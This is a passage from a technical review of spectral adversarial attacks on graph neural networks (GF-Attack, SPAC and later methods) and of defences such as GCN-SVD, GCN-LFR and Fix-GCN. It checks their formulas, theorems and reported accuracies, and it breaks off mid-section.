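where cᵢ = ‖uᵢᵀX‖² measures how much of the features lies along the i-th eigenvector. Chang and colleagues consider this hard to optimise and maximise an upper bound instead, the product of Σ sᵢ² and Σ cᵢ. They write the filter of SGC as (I + Â)ᴷ, so sᵢ is (λᵢ + 1)ᴷ, and the score becomes

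Σ (λᵢ + 1)²ᴷ · Σ cᵢ.

Most of the experiments use K = 2 and N − T = 128, so both sums run over the 128 smallest eigenvalues of Â, which are the highest frequencies. "Low rank" is a loose description of this approximation, since F_T keeps all but 128 of Cora's more than 2,000 eigenvectors.

The filter nearly blocks the components in the sum. For K = 2, the term (λ + 1)⁴ is 0.0001 at λ = −0.9 and 0.06 at λ = −0.5. To increase the score, the attacker has to move these eigenvalues away from −1, which makes the filter pass more of the high frequencies. This fits the idea that a graph convolution works by removing high-frequency noise.

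To attack a target node t, GF-Attack proceeds as follows:

1. It computes the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of Â once, on the clean graph.
2. It lists every pair (v, t). If the two nodes share an edge, the candidate change is to delete it, and otherwise to add one.
3. For each candidate it estimates the new eigenvalues and computes the score.
4. It makes the changes with the highest scores, up to the budget.

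Nettack recalculates its scores after every change, whereas GF-Attack ranks all candidates once.

The features do not affect the ranking. In the 2021 version, Chang and colleagues compute the second sum, Σ cᵢ, with the eigenvectors of the clean graph, so it is the same for every candidate. The 2019 formula contains the eigenvectors of the changed graph, but the algorithm never updates them. GF-Attack therefore ranks edges by eigenvalues alone, even though Chang and colleagues criticise an earlier spectral attack for ignoring the features.

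### How one edge moves an eigenvalue

Computing a new eigendecomposition for every candidate would take far too long, so GF-Attack uses a first-order estimate. Bojchevski and Günnemann had already used the same kind of estimate against DeepWalk, in *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning* (2018). Take an eigenvector of Â with eigenvalue λ and divide its value at each node by the square root of the node's degree. Call the result f. Adding an edge between nodes i and j changes the eigenvalue by approximately

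Δλ ≈ 2fᵢfⱼ − λ(fᵢ² + fⱼ²),

and deleting an edge reverses the sign. The first term comes from the new entry in the adjacency matrix. The second comes from the higher degrees of i and j, which reduce the weights of all their other edges.

The path of three nodes, with an edge added between nodes 1 and 3, is a convenient test. For the high-frequency eigenvector, f is 1/2 at both nodes and λ is −1, so the formula gives 2 · 1/4 + (1/4 + 1/4) = 1. The three results are:

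| λ on the path | Predicted change | True change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | −1 | −1/2 |
| −1 | +1 | +1/2 |

The formula gets the directions of both changes right but doubles their size. This error is serious for GF-Attack's score. If the score sums over the two smaller eigenvalues and K is 2, the sum is 1 on the path. The formula predicts that these two eigenvalues swap values, so the estimated sum is still 1, but the true sum on the triangle is 1/16 + 1/16 = 1/8.

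The estimate is poor because the formula uses a slope, and adding a whole edge is a large change to such a small graph. If the new edge had weight t instead of 1, the two nonzero changes would have size t/(1 + t), while the formula gives t. These values are close for t = 0.1 (0.091 and 0.1), but an edge of weight 1 doubles the degrees of nodes 1 and 3. In a larger graph the error should be smaller at well-connected nodes, but nodes in Cora have fewer than four neighbours on average.

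The formula also helps explain which edges GF-Attack selects. At λ = −1 it reduces to (fᵢ + fⱼ)², which is never negative, so to first order, adding an edge can't lower such an eigenvalue and deleting one can't raise it. The score therefore favours additions for components near this end of the spectrum. It also favours low-degree nodes, because f includes a factor of 1/√d. In a network with seven classes, a new edge to an arbitrary node usually joins two different classes, so an attacker who mostly adds edges will lower homophily without knowing any labels.

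### Results with a budget of one edge

Chang and colleagues compared GF-Attack with four attackers that also work without labels or weights. RL-S2V uses reinforcement learning to choose edges and can only delete them. A_class is the attack of Bojchevski and Günnemann. The other two choose edges by the degrees of their endpoints or at random. Each attacker could change one edge per target. On Cora, the accuracy of a two-layer GCN was 80.20% before the attack and fell by the following numbers of points:

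| Attack | 2019 paper | 2021 version, poisoning | 2021 version, evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GF-Attack | 7.60 | 5.56 | 4.76 |
| RL-S2V | 5.20 | 4.10 | 3.25 |
| A_class | 3.62 | 3.89 | 2.83 |
| Degree | 2.21 | 3.50 | 2.21 |
| Random | 1.90 | 1.81 | 1.22 |

GF-Attack comes first in every column, but the later figures are clearly lower, and its lead over RL-S2V shrinks from 2.4 points to about 1.5. It was also the strongest attack against GCN and SGC on Citeseer and Pubmed. A_class did slightly better against DeepWalk on Cora and Citeseer in the 2019 comparison. GF-Attack is much faster than its main competitors. On Citeseer it took 13 seconds per target, while A_class took 147 and RL-S2V took 223.

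These results show that an attacker can do some damage without knowing the weights. They are weaker evidence that the damage comes from the filter. RL-S2V can't add edges, and the random attacker both adds and deletes them, so part of GF-Attack's lead may come from its tendency to add edges. When Zügner and colleagues tested Nettack, even random edges from the target to nodes of other classes did a lot of damage, although with a larger budget. An attacker that adds edges to random nodes would have been a useful control.

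In the 2021 version, GF-Attack used the score designed for GCN and lowered ChebNet's accuracy on Cora by 9.10 points, more than it lowered GCN's. Chang and colleagues take this as evidence that the attack generalises beyond fixed filters. But ChebNet learns its own frequency response, which may differ a lot from the (λ + 1)ᴷ that the score assumes. If the attack works equally well when that assumption is wrong, the exact response may matter less than the edges.

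### Where the score departs from the damage

GF-Attack maximises an upper bound on the loss, but raising the bound doesn't always raise the loss. In the 2021 version, Chang and colleagues try to solve this problem with a theorem stating that the two are "monotonically related". They observe that, if no eigenvalue is negative, neither the loss nor the bound decreases when one of the eigenvalues grows. They conclude that whenever either the loss or the bound rises, so does the other.

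The conclusion doesn't follow if some eigenvalues grow while others shrink. Suppose there are two components with cᵢ equal to 1 and 0.1, and an edge moves the squared eigenvalues from (1, 0) to (0, 2):

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, Σ sᵢ²cᵢ | 1 | 0.2 |
| Bound, Σ sᵢ² · Σ cᵢ | 1.1 | 2.2 |

The bound doubles while the loss falls by four fifths. The attacker has strengthened a component that contributes little to the features and removed the one that contributes most.

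Mixed changes like this are normal. Â has only zeros on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues sum to zero on every graph, and an edge that raises one eigenvalue has to lower another. The theorem can still hold for a particular edge, because the eigenvalues that fall may all lie outside the 128 in the score, but this is not guaranteed.

An attacker that keeps the clean eigenvectors anyway doesn't need the bound for speed. It can compute every cᵢ once and then evaluate Σ sᵢ²cᵢ directly for each candidate. This would take hardly any longer than computing the bound, and the features would influence the ranking again.

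### SPAC maximises the distance between spectra

GF-Attack considers only one end of the spectrum. Lin, Blaser and Wang (2022), in *Graph Structural Attack by Perturbing Spectral Distance*, use all of it. Their attack, SPAC, looks for edge changes that move the filter's response as far as possible, summed over all frequencies. For the response 1 − μ of a first-order graph convolution, the constant cancels, which leaves the spectral distance

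D = √(Σ (μᵢ − μᵢ′)²),

where μᵢ and μᵢ′ are the eigenvalues of L before and after the attack, each in increasing order. Weights, labels and features do not appear in this formula, and neither does the number of layers.

SPAC assigns each pair of nodes a probability of adding or deleting the edge between them. It adjusts all these probabilities together over 100 steps of gradient ascent on D, then samples the changes. Unlike GF-Attack, it can account for the combined effect of several edges. The gradient exists only if all eigenvalues are distinct, but symmetric graphs such as the triangle have repeated eigenvalues, so Lin and colleagues add a tiny amount of noise to the adjacency matrix.

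Each step requires a full eigendecomposition, whose running time grows with the cube of the number of nodes. A faster version, SPAC-approx, uses only the 128 lowest and 64 highest frequencies. It computes these eigenvalues exactly every ten steps and estimates their changes in between. On Cora, this reduced the running time from 213 to 75 seconds, compared with 67 for GF-Attack.

The estimate in SPAC-approx also has a flaw. The first-order change in an ordinary eigenvalue of L is uᵀ(L′ − L)u, but Lin and colleagues subtract a further term that involves the row sums of L′ − L. A term like this belongs in the formula for A and its degrees, but they carried it over to L, where it has no clear purpose. On the path, the plain formula predicts changes of 0.04, 0.50 and −0.54, close to the true values of 0, 0.50 and −0.50. With the extra term, the predictions are 0.04, 0.79 and −0.66. The plain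 formula is also much more accurate here than the one in GF-Attack, because it uses the exact new matrix and treats only the eigenvectors as fixed.

Lin and colleagues trained a two-layer GCN with 20 labelled nodes per class and let each attacker change 5% of the edges. Besides Cora and Citeseer, they used a network of political blogs without node features (Polblogs) and a social network (Blogcatalog). The misclassification rates under evasion, in percent, were:

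| Attack | What the attacker uses | Cora | Citeseer | Polblogs | Blogcatalog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.4 | 29.5 | 12.8 | 27.6 |
| Random | Edges | 18.9 | 30.1 | 15.3 | 28.0 |
| GF-Attack | Edges and features | 19.8 | 31.1 | 17.9 | 33.3 |
| DICE | Edges and labels | 20.5 | 30.8 | 20.2 | 32.9 |
| SPAC | Edges | 22.0 | 31.4 | 21.2 | 35.4 |
| PGD-C&W | Gradients of the trained model | 24.9 | 38.8 | 21.6 | 44.7 |

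SPAC did better than the other attacks that don't use the trained model. On Cora, GF-Attack raised the error by only 1.4 points, compared with 0.5 for random changes, although it was designed for single targets. DICE, a simple rule that deletes edges within classes and adds edges between them, did about as well as GF-Attack without any spectral calculation.

Knowing the weights still helps an attacker a lot on most of these graphs. On Citeseer, PGD-C&W raised the error by 9.3 points, while SPAC raised it by 1.9. SPAC came close only on Polblogs. The gap is larger for poisoning, where the weights adapt to the damaged graph. Meta-Self, the version of Metattack that predicts the test labels, brought the error on Cora to 42.7%, against 22.2% for SPAC. An attacker can therefore do damage using only the spectrum, but much less than by also using the model and labels.

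Spectral distance seems to add information that gradients don't capture. Lin and colleagues added this distance to the objectives of five attacks that use the model or labels, and the error rose in 18 of 20 comparisons. For Meta-Self on Cora, it rose from 42.7% to 48.9%. But the spectral change may not be the reason. With a large budget on Cora, the combined attack added more edges between classes than the original attack and removed fewer of them. Both homophily and the spectrum changed, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

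### The missing eigenvectors

In their conclusion, Lin and colleagues acknowledge that SPAC doesn't control the eigenvectors, which also play an important role in the filter. In the path example, replacing the edge between nodes 2 and 3 with one between nodes 1 and 3 gives another path of three nodes, with node 1 in the middle instead of node 2. Its eigenvalues are still 1, 0 and −1, so the spectral distance is zero, and these changes wouldn't increase SPAC's objective. Yet for a spike at node 1, the output of Â moves by 0.71. Turning the original path into a triangle gives a spectral distance of 0.71 but moves the same output by only 0.54.

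In a large citation graph, the spectrum also stays the same if two papers on different topics exchange all their citations, because this only swaps the two nodes' places in the graph. Both papers now have the wrong neighbours, and the model is likely to misclassify them. A change in the spectrum proves that the filter matrix has changed, but an attack can alter predictions without changing the spectrum.

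Lin and colleagues also cite theoretical results that link the eigenvalues to how well a graph network generalises. In one, the bound on the gap between training and test error grows with the largest Laplacian eigenvalue. An attacker can raise this eigenvalue only slightly on citation networks, since Wu and colleagues found that without self-loops it is already close to its maximum of 2.

### Spectral attacks of 2025 and 2026

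More recent work still uses eigenvalues and eigenvectors but has mostly moved away from attacking edges through the filter alone. *LapDDPM* (2025), a method for generating single-cell data, uses the first-order change of an eigenvalue to perturb edge weights during training. It does this to make the model more robust, not to attack a classifier.

Kohli and Sikdar (2026), in *PEANUT*, study an attacker who can't alter existing edges but can add new nodes to the graph, such as fake accounts. Take a two-layer SGC and give the new nodes features of zero. If B contains the weights of the edges between old and new nodes, and the rest of the normalised matrix stays the same, the scores of the old nodes change by

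BBᵀXΘ.

For a fixed total size of B, the change is largest when the columns of B are multiples of one vector, the leading eigenvector of (XΘ)(XΘ)ᵀ. This eigenvector depends on the model's transformed features, XΘ, so an attacker has to know Θ to compute the optimal attack, even for the simplest linear model.

Kohli and Sikdar avoid the need for access to the weights by querying the model once and using its outputs Z in place of XΘ, though Z still contains information about the weights. Their mathematical justification is weak because it relies on an upper bound that depends only on the size of B, not its direction. They do report that the attack lowers performance across several models and tasks, but less than the version with known weights does.

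The clearest test of the filter-only view comes from an attack on features. Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, remove the nonlinearities from a GCN with K layers, so that a change ΔX in the features alters the scores by SᴷΔXW, where W is the product of the weight matrices. They then solve for the ΔX of a given total size that changes the scores most. The solution is a product of two factors:

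ΔX = c · v wᵀ.

The vector v depends only on the graph and gives each node's share of the change. Its entries are proportional to √(dᵢ + 1), and it is the lowest-frequency eigenvector of S. The filter multiplies this component by 1, whatever the filter's order, so no other pattern over the nodes is weakened less. The vector w depends only on the trained weights and is the mixture of features that they amplify most. The scalar c sets the size of the change.

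To test whether both factors matter, Mafi and colleagues replaced each in turn with a random one. On graphs with continuous features, either replacement reduced the damage by a factor of four to five. On graphs with binary features, either replacement left the attack no better than random noise. An attacker who knew only the filter would know v but have to guess w. These experiments concern changes to features, and Mafi and colleagues leave edges to future work, so the results don't directly refute GF-Attack or SPAC.

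Transfer experiments by Mafi and colleagues suggest that an attacker doesn't need the victim's weights when the features are continuous. They computed the attack on a GCN and applied it unchanged to four other architectures. On the versions of Pubmed and Cora-ML they used, which have continuous features, the other models lost 97 to 104% as much accuracy as the GCN. They attribute this to w being nearly the same for all models trained on the same data. On binary features, where the models do not share w, only 21 to 69% of the accuracy loss carried over.

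## The view that low frequencies are the safer part of the spectrum

GF-Attack and SPAC search for edge changes that shift the eigenvalues of the graph matrix. If attacks shift some eigenvalues much more than others, a defender could build a model on the more stable ones. Several defences assume that these are the low frequencies. This would be convenient on citation networks, where the low frequencies also contain most of the class information.

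### GCN-SVD keeps the leading components

The idea began with *All You Need Is Low (Rank)* (Entezari, Al-Sayouri et al., 2020), which compared the singular values of the adjacency matrix A before and after Nettack attacks. The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, each weighted by a nonnegative singular value. The attacks changed the small singular values but hardly changed the large ones. The paper's defence, GCN-SVD, therefore keeps only the ten leading components of the adjacency matrix and of the feature matrix, and trains a GCN on the result.

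They explain the observation by the shape of a direct attack. When a node of degree d is attacked with a budget of d + 2, the changed edges form a star around it, and the star's largest singular value is √(d + 2). If the graph's tenth singular value is larger than this, keeping only the matrix's first ten components should remove the attack. They estimate that fewer than 0.4% of the nodes in each of three networks have a degree too high for this to work.

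Entezari and colleagues attacked 40 nodes on each of five random splits and let Nettack change both edges and features. The shares of targets that the model classified correctly were:

| | Citeseer | Cora-ML | Polblogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, clean graph | 83% | 82% | 90% |
| GCN, after Nettack | 2% | 1% | 9% |
| GCN-SVD, clean graph | 80% | 76% | 84% |
| GCN-SVD, after Nettack | 64% | 59% | 62% |

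The defence clearly works against this attack, but the explanation is incomplete. It assumes that the graph and the attack each keep their own components when they are added together, which is generally false. It also applies to the target's genuine edges, which form a star with a largest singular value of √d, so the defence should remove them too. The defence mostly keeps the pattern of large, well-connected groups. The loss of 3 to 6 points on the clean graphs is consistent with this.

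Entezari and colleagues also tested whether an attack could affect the leading singular components. Their variant of Nettack, LowBlow, replaces some of the leading singular components of the attack with those of the clean graph. Against LowBlow, GCN-SVD classified only 31 to 38% of the targets correctly. But LowBlow noticeably changes the degrees of the best-connected nodes, and when they allowed only edges that preserve the degree distribution, the changes moved back to the small singular values. They conclude that unnoticeable attacks must be high-rank. This evidence covers only one way of modifying Nettack, and LowBlow was not optimised against the defended model as an adaptive attack would be.

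*Efficient Low-Rank GNN Defense Against Structural Attacks* (2023) states that Metattack also leaves the leading components unperturbed. If so, GCN-SVD should resist Metattack about as well as it resists Nettack, but in the comparisons below it often does not.

### Small singular values are not high frequencies

Later papers inaccurately describe GCN-SVD as a defence that keeps the low frequencies and drops the high ones. The singular values of a symmetric matrix are the absolute values of its eigenvalues, so a large singular value can belong to either end of the spectrum.

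On the path of three nodes, the adjacency matrix A has eigenvalues √2, 0 and −√2, and singular values √2, √2 and 0. Keeping the two components with the largest singular values recovers the whole path, including its highest frequency, and drops only the middle component. A star with d leaves behaves the same way. Its eigenvalues are √d, −√d and otherwise zeros, so a well-connected node can contribute a low-frequency and a high-frequency component of equal size.

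The smallest singular values therefore correspond roughly to the middle of the spectrum, but not exactly, because GCN-SVD decomposes A, while the frequencies in this debate come from Â. Still, the observation about Nettack doesn't show that low frequencies are safer than high ones. If anything, it suggests that the middle changes most, which conflicts with a rival view that the middle is the safe part.

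### The robust interval

Chang, Rong and colleagues (2021) compared low and high frequencies directly in *Not All Low-Pass Filters are Robust in Graph Convolutional Networks*. They built a defence using the first-order formula for eigenvalue changes from GF-Attack, which they had designed earlier. They classed components with λ above 0 as low-frequency and those with λ below 0 as high-frequency.

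For an edge added between nodes i and j, write p = 2fᵢfⱼ and q = fᵢ² + fⱼ², where f is again the rescaled eigenvector. The formula is then

Δλ ≈ p − λq.

Take one high-frequency component, with the subscript h, and one low-frequency component, with the subscript l. The theorem states that the low-frequency eigenvalue moves less than the high-frequency one if

max(0, (pₗ − pₕ + λₕqₕ)/qₗ) < λₗ < min(1, (pₗ + pₕ − λₕqₕ)/qₗ).

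Chang and colleagues call this range the robust interval. The expression pₕ − λₕqₕ equals Δλₕ, the change in the high-frequency eigenvalue, so the condition is that λₗ lies within Δλₕ/qₗ of pₗ/qₗ. This is the inequality |Δλₗ| < Δλₕ solved for λₗ, so the theorem restates the condition that the low-frequency eigenvalue changes less than the high-frequency one. The interval differs for every edge and every pair of components, so the theorem doesn't identify a fixed band of safe frequencies.

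A companion theorem compares components near the two ends of the spectrum. There, the low-frequency eigenvalue moves less if

(fᵢ + fⱼ)² for the high-frequency component > (fᵢ − fⱼ)² for the low-frequency one.

The left side is the change at λ = −1, and the right side is the size of the change at λ = 1. Edges that violate the condition can change low frequencies more, which explains the paper's title.

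The right side is large when the edge joins two nodes with very different low-frequency values. In a homophilic graph, low-frequency waves tend to differ between classes, so edges between classes are the most likely to violate the condition. Metattack mostly adds edges of this kind.

A path of four nodes shows the problem. Adding an edge between its two ends turns it into a ring:

| λ on the path | Values at the two ends | Predicted change | True change |
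|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Equal | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 | Opposite | −1 | −1/2 |
| −1/2 | Equal | +1 | +1/2 |
| −1 | Opposite | 0 | 0 |

The eigenvector for the lowest nonzero frequency, λ = 1/2, is positive on one half of the path and negative on the other. The new edge connects the two halves and shifts this eigenvalue by 1/2, but leaves the highest eigenvalue unchanged.

### An assumption that only an empty graph satisfies

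Chang and colleagues assume that the eigenvectors form an orthonormal basis of non-negative vectors. They take this assumption from *Graph Neural Networks Exponentially Lose Expressive Power for Node Classification* (2019), which defines a non-negative vector as one whose entries are all at least zero.

No graph with edges has an orthogonal basis of non-negative eigenvectors of Â. If two non-negative vectors are orthogonal, the products of their corresponding entries sum to zero. None of these products is negative, so all are zero, and the vectors can't both be positive at the same node. A basis for N nodes needs N such vectors, so each has exactly one nonzero entry. Â is then diagonal, and since its diagonal entries are all zero, the graph has no edges. The assumption is reasonable if restricted to the eigenvectors with λ = 1, because one can choose one non-negative vector for each connected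 component.

The proof in the appendix to *Not All Low-Pass Filters are Robust in Graph Convolutional Networks* uses non-negativity only to fix a few signs at the two ends of the changed edge, which requires much less than the full assumption. If the high-frequency component has the same sign at both ends, pₕ is positive, and so is Δλₕ. At λₕ = −1, no assumption is necessary because the change is (fᵢ + fⱼ)². At λₕ = −1/2, the change can be negative if the two values have opposite signs and similar sizes.

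Replacing Δλₕ with its absolute value repairs the interval for a single edge, and it then holds for any signs. Two other claims do not survive:

- The proof that the interval always contains some value between 0 and 1 requires pₗ to be positive. If the low-frequency component has opposite signs at the two ends, the interval is centred below zero and may contain no low frequency at all. This is the case in which an edge joins two communities.
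- The extension to several edges requires all the changes in the high-frequency eigenvalue to have the same sign. Otherwise they can cancel each other, while the changes in the low-frequency eigenvalue add up.

Even for one edge, the proof shows only that some number lies in the interval, and the graph may have no eigenvalue there. Chang and colleagues therefore checked numerically how many eigenvalues do. They took the lowest quarter of the frequencies on five datasets and computed the interval for one-edge attacks on 40 target nodes. On average, about 40% of the eigenvalues fell inside. This figure may be too low, because the interval as they write it is empty whenever Δλₕ is negative, even if the low-frequency eigenvalue moves less. But the result gives little support to a general rule that low frequencies are safer.

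### GCN-LFR trains on two filters

Nobody can compute the robust interval before knowing which edges the attacker will change, so Chang and colleagues try to learn it. Their defence, GCN-LFR, trains an ordinary GCN together with an auxiliary network that has access only to the low frequencies. A layer of the auxiliary network computes

ReLU(U F Uᵀ H Θ),

where the columns of U are the k lowest-frequency eigenvectors of the attacked graph, F is a diagonal matrix of k learned factors, H is the layer's input and Θ is a weight matrix that the two networks share. They choose k between 5 and 50% of the number of nodes. In each training epoch, a random draw decides which of the two networks to optimise. After training, the GCN makes the predictions alone, on the attacked graph.

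The theorem gives little support to this design because it concerns eigenvalues, which the auxiliary network replaces with learned factors. The network still takes its eigenvectors from the attacked graph, and the theorem doesn't bound how far an attack can move them. The final GCN also uses the full filter, so the defence can only work through the weights. That may be a sensible way to defend against poisoning, since when Zügner and Günnemann swapped weights between models, they found that most of Metattack's harm came from the weights.

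Chang and colleagues tested a single changed edge per target with Nettack, and 10% changed edges with Metattack. For a GCN, the accuracies in percent were:

| Defence | Nettack: Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed | Metattack: Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.0 | 42.5 | 45.0 | 70.1 | 65.7 | 80.7 |
| GCN-Jaccard | 67.5 | 62.5 | 55.0 | 76.0 | 68.0 | 84.5 |
| GCN-SVD | 70.0 | 82.5 | 60.0 | 71.7 | 66.4 | 82.3 |
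| GNNGuard | 77.5 | 72.5 | 77.5 | 76.4 | 68.7 | 84.8 |
| Pro-GNN | – | – | – | 77.3 | 69.3 | 85.2 |
| GCN-LFR | 80.0 | 77.5 | 82.5 | 77.7 | 69.0 | 85.5 |

GCN-Jaccard deletes edges between nodes with dissimilar features, and GNNGuard gives such edges less weight. Pro-GNN learns a cleaned version of the graph during training.

The Nettack columns come from a single run on 40 target nodes, all of which the model classified correctly on the clean graph. Each node accounts for 2.5 points, so on Cora GCN-LFR beat GCN-SVD by four nodes and GNNGuard by one. It is more persuasive that GCN-LFR beat GNNGuard in all 25 combinations of five models and five datasets, although by only one to five nodes. Under Metattack, GCN-LFR's margins over the best competitor were below one point, and Pro-GNN did slightly better on Citeseer. GCN-SVD improved on the undefended GCN by only 0.7 to 1.6 points on the citation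 networks.

The size of the improvement under Metattack is also uncertain. In the main comparison, the undefended GCN reached 70.1% on Cora and GCN-LFR added 7.6 points. In a second comparison in the same paper, the undefended GCN reached 77.1% and GCN-LFR added only 2.0 points.

The second comparison includes a version of GCN-LFR that keeps the actual low-frequency eigenvalues instead of learning the factors. This version most directly tests the idea that a low-frequency filter gives robustness, and under Metattack it was less accurate than an undefended GCN on all five datasets (for example, 72.6% against 77.1% on Cora). Training on the low-frequency network alone also led to severe underfitting. The benefit therefore depends on the learned factors. It may come from having to find weights that work with two different filters, whichever frequencies the second one passes. Repeating the experiment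 with middle- or high-frequency eigenvectors would show whether the low ones matter.

### A low-pass filter for messages

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Robust Node Classification via Low-Pass Message Passing*, use "low-pass" in another sense. They rewrite the averaging step of a GCN so that node i keeps its own features hᵢ and adds the differences from its neighbours:

new hᵢ = hᵢ + (1/dᵢ) Σ βᵢⱼ(hⱼ − hᵢ), for neighbours j.

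Here dᵢ includes the self-loop, and all βᵢⱼ are 1 in the ordinary average. Wang and colleagues instead set

βᵢⱼ = R / max(R, ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖).

Neighbours that differ from a node by less than R have their usual influence on it. Beyond R, a neighbour's weight shrinks so that it never contributes a difference larger than R. The defence works because an attacker gains most by joining nodes with very different features.

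This limit applies to differences along single edges, not to frequencies in the spectrum. The weights depend on the signal, so the layer has no frequency response. It may even preserve high frequencies that an ordinary GCN would remove. If two nodes with the values 0 and 10 are joined only to each other, the ordinary average moves both to 5. With R = 1, the new values are 0.5 and 9.5, so most of the difference remains.

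Limiting each edge in this way makes it possible to prove a guarantee. Suppose an attacker may change at most a fraction Δ of the edges at every node. In one layer, the changed edges can contribute at most about RΔ to a node's value, and the reweighting of its other edges contributes at most as much again. Differences from earlier layers can grow by a factor of up to four, times the size of the weight matrix. For a two-layer network whose weight matrices have norm 1, the log-probability of any class at any node changes by at most

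10RΔ.

(Wang and colleagues give a slightly smaller bound, 10RΔ/(1 + Δ), but their detailed proof covers added edges only. Repeating the steps for deleted edges gives 10RΔ.)

With R = 1, the bound limits the change in a class probability to a factor of 1.65 when Δ = 5% and a factor of 12 when Δ = 25%. A factor of 12 is too large to protect most predictions, and a single new edge amounts to 25% at a node with three neighbours, a typical number in Cora. The proof compares the clean and attacked graphs under the same weights, so it covers evasion but not poisoning. Wang and colleagues checked the bound with random attacks on a random graph with an average degree of 100 and random weights of norm 1. These conditions are much easier than a real attack on a trained network.

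The experimental results are more encouraging than the guarantee. With two changed edges per target on average, the method raised a GCN's accuracy on Cora from 51.1% to 66.2% under evasion by RL-S2V, and from 49.2% to 64.3% under poisoning by Nettack. The best competing defences reached 61.3% and 61.2% respectively. Varying R shows that the limit is responsible for the improvement. At R = 10 the limit has little effect, and accuracy under RL-S2V was 51.4%, almost the same as for the GCN. At R = 0.1 the model makes almost no use of a node's neighbours, and accuracy was 58.1%. The best values of R were between 0.5 and 2. The method does make a model more robust, but for reasons that have little to do with low graph frequencies. It is most similar to GCN-Jaccard and GNNGuard, which also reduce the influence of edges between dissimilar nodes.

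### Fix-GCN

The low-frequency view is still current. Khan, Ben Hamza and Youssef (2025), in *Fixed-Point Graph Convolutional Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, aim to reduce high frequencies while preserving low ones, and to include information from the second hop, because direct attacks change the first. Their model, Fix-GCN, starts from the response

h(μ) = 1 / ((1 + s)μ − sμ²),

where s is a number between 0 and 1. They use s = 0.2, which gives a factor of 8.5 at μ = 0.1, 1 at μ = 1 and 0.63 at μ = 2.

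At μ = 0 the denominator is zero, so the filter is undefined at the lowest frequency. Khan and colleagues compute it by repeating the step

H ← PH + X, with P = (1 − s)Â + sÂ².

P multiplies the lowest-frequency component by 1, so every step adds the original component again and the sum grows without limit. In practice this does no harm, because each layer of Fix-GCN takes only one step:

ReLU(PHW + XW̃).

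W and W̃ are separate weight matrices, and the second term, a residual connection, feeds the original features into every layer. But a network of two such layers is no longer the filter that motivated it. With s = 0.2, the relevant factors are:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended filter h | Unbounded | 1 | 0.63 |
| P alone | 1 | 0 | −0.6 |
| X + PX | 2 | 1 | 0.4 |
| X − PX | 0 | 1 | 1.6 |

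P alone removes the middle frequency and passes more than half of the highest one. Adding X to PX with equal weight gives a low-pass filter, but subtracting PX from X gives a high-pass one. Training can produce either because W and W̃ are separate, so the design does not enforce low-pass filtering.

Khan and colleagues tested Fix-GCN against poisoning by Metattack with up to 25% changed edges. These are some of the accuracies in percent, where Mid-GCN is a model that passes the middle frequencies:

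| | Cora: clean | 25% | Citeseer: clean | 25% | Pubmed: clean | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 83.5 | 47.5 | 72.0 | 56.9 | 87.2 | 75.5 |
| GCN-SVD | 80.6 | 52.1 | 70.7 | 57.2 | 83.4 | 82.7 |
| Pro-GNN | 85.4 | 69.7 | 73.3 | 69.0 | 87.3 | 86.8 |
| Mid-GCN | 84.6 | 72.9 | 74.2 | 69.1 | 85.7 | 77.8 |
| Fix-GCN | 84.8 | 77.6 | 73.7 | 70.5 | 88.3 | 86.9 |

Fix-GCN lost 7 points on Cora, while the GCN lost 36. Its lead was much smaller on Citeseer, and on Pubmed it nearly tied with Pro-GNN. It also did best on GitHub, a denser social network, but there the attack lowered the GCN's accuracy by only 0.2 points, so this result is weak evidence about robustness. GCN-SVD did well on Pubmed but offered little protection on Cora and almost none on Citeseer, although it discards the small singular values that Metattack supposedly alters.

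Fix-GCN also beat most competitors when Khan and colleagues used Nettack with one to five changes per target, added random edges, flipped random features, or applied DICE to the trained model. None of these attacks was designed specifically to defeat Fix-GCN.

These results don't show that the filter makes the network robust. Khan and colleagues credit the residual connection for the resistance to changed features. That connection may also help against changed edges, because it lets the network classify a node partly from its own features, whatever its neighbours are. The natural baseline for the filter is a GCN with residual connections, which is what remains when s = 0 removes the second-hop term from each layer. Their sensitivity test omits this setting and varies s only from 0.1 to 0.9. Accuracy is best at 0.2, where first-order propagation has four times the weight of the second-order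 term.

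## The view that even hops or middle frequencies are safer

Fix-GCN includes the second hop because direct attacks change the first one. EvenNet, an earlier model, leaves out the first hop and all other odd hops. Mid-GCN passes the middle frequencies, on the grounds that attacks disturb them least. The EvenNet and Mid-GCN filters are closely related, although the EvenNet paper describes its filter as suppressing the middle frequencies. Under the same attack, the two models reach almost the same accuracy.

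### Friends of friends and enemies of enemies

*EvenNet* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) starts from balance theory, which holds that in social relations a friend's friend and an enemy's enemy are both friends. In a network of people who belong to two camps, a direct neighbour is usually a friend if the network is homophilic and an enemy if it is heterophilic, but a neighbour's neighbour is usually a friend in both cases.

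EvenNet therefore keeps only the even powers of Â:

Z = Σ wₖ Â²ᵏ f(X), for k from 0 to K/2.

This is GPRGNN's design, including the network f and the learned coefficients wₖ, but without odd powers or self-loops. Self-loops must be removed because they let a two-step walk stay at the same node for one step, so S² also reaches direct neighbours.

Let h be the homophily of a graph with two classes, and suppose that each step of a random walk stays within the current class with probability h, whatever happened before. A two-step walk ends in the class where it began if both steps stay or both switch, which has the probability

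p₂ = h² + (1 − h)².

The probability that a walk of k steps ends in the class where it started is (1 + (2h − 1)ᵏ)/2. If h is below 1/2, 2h − 1 is negative, so a walk with an odd number of steps is more likely to end in the other class. With an even number of steps, the walk is always at least as likely to end in its starting class, because an even power can't be negative.

Lei and colleagues turn this into a theorem about filters. They assume that a graph's homophily h is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Averaged over these graphs, odd hops favour neither class, so removing them reduces the variation in how well the filter separates the classes without lowering the average. The conclusion follows, but the assumption doesn't describe an attack. Half of these graphs are heterophilic, whereas an attacker who may change 5% of the edges can't turn a graph with a homophily of 0.8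 into a heterophilic one. On graphs that remain homophilic, a filter without odd hops loses useful information.

### When two hops are more stable than one

The formula for p₂ also shows how much an attack changes the second hop. Two examples give opposite results:

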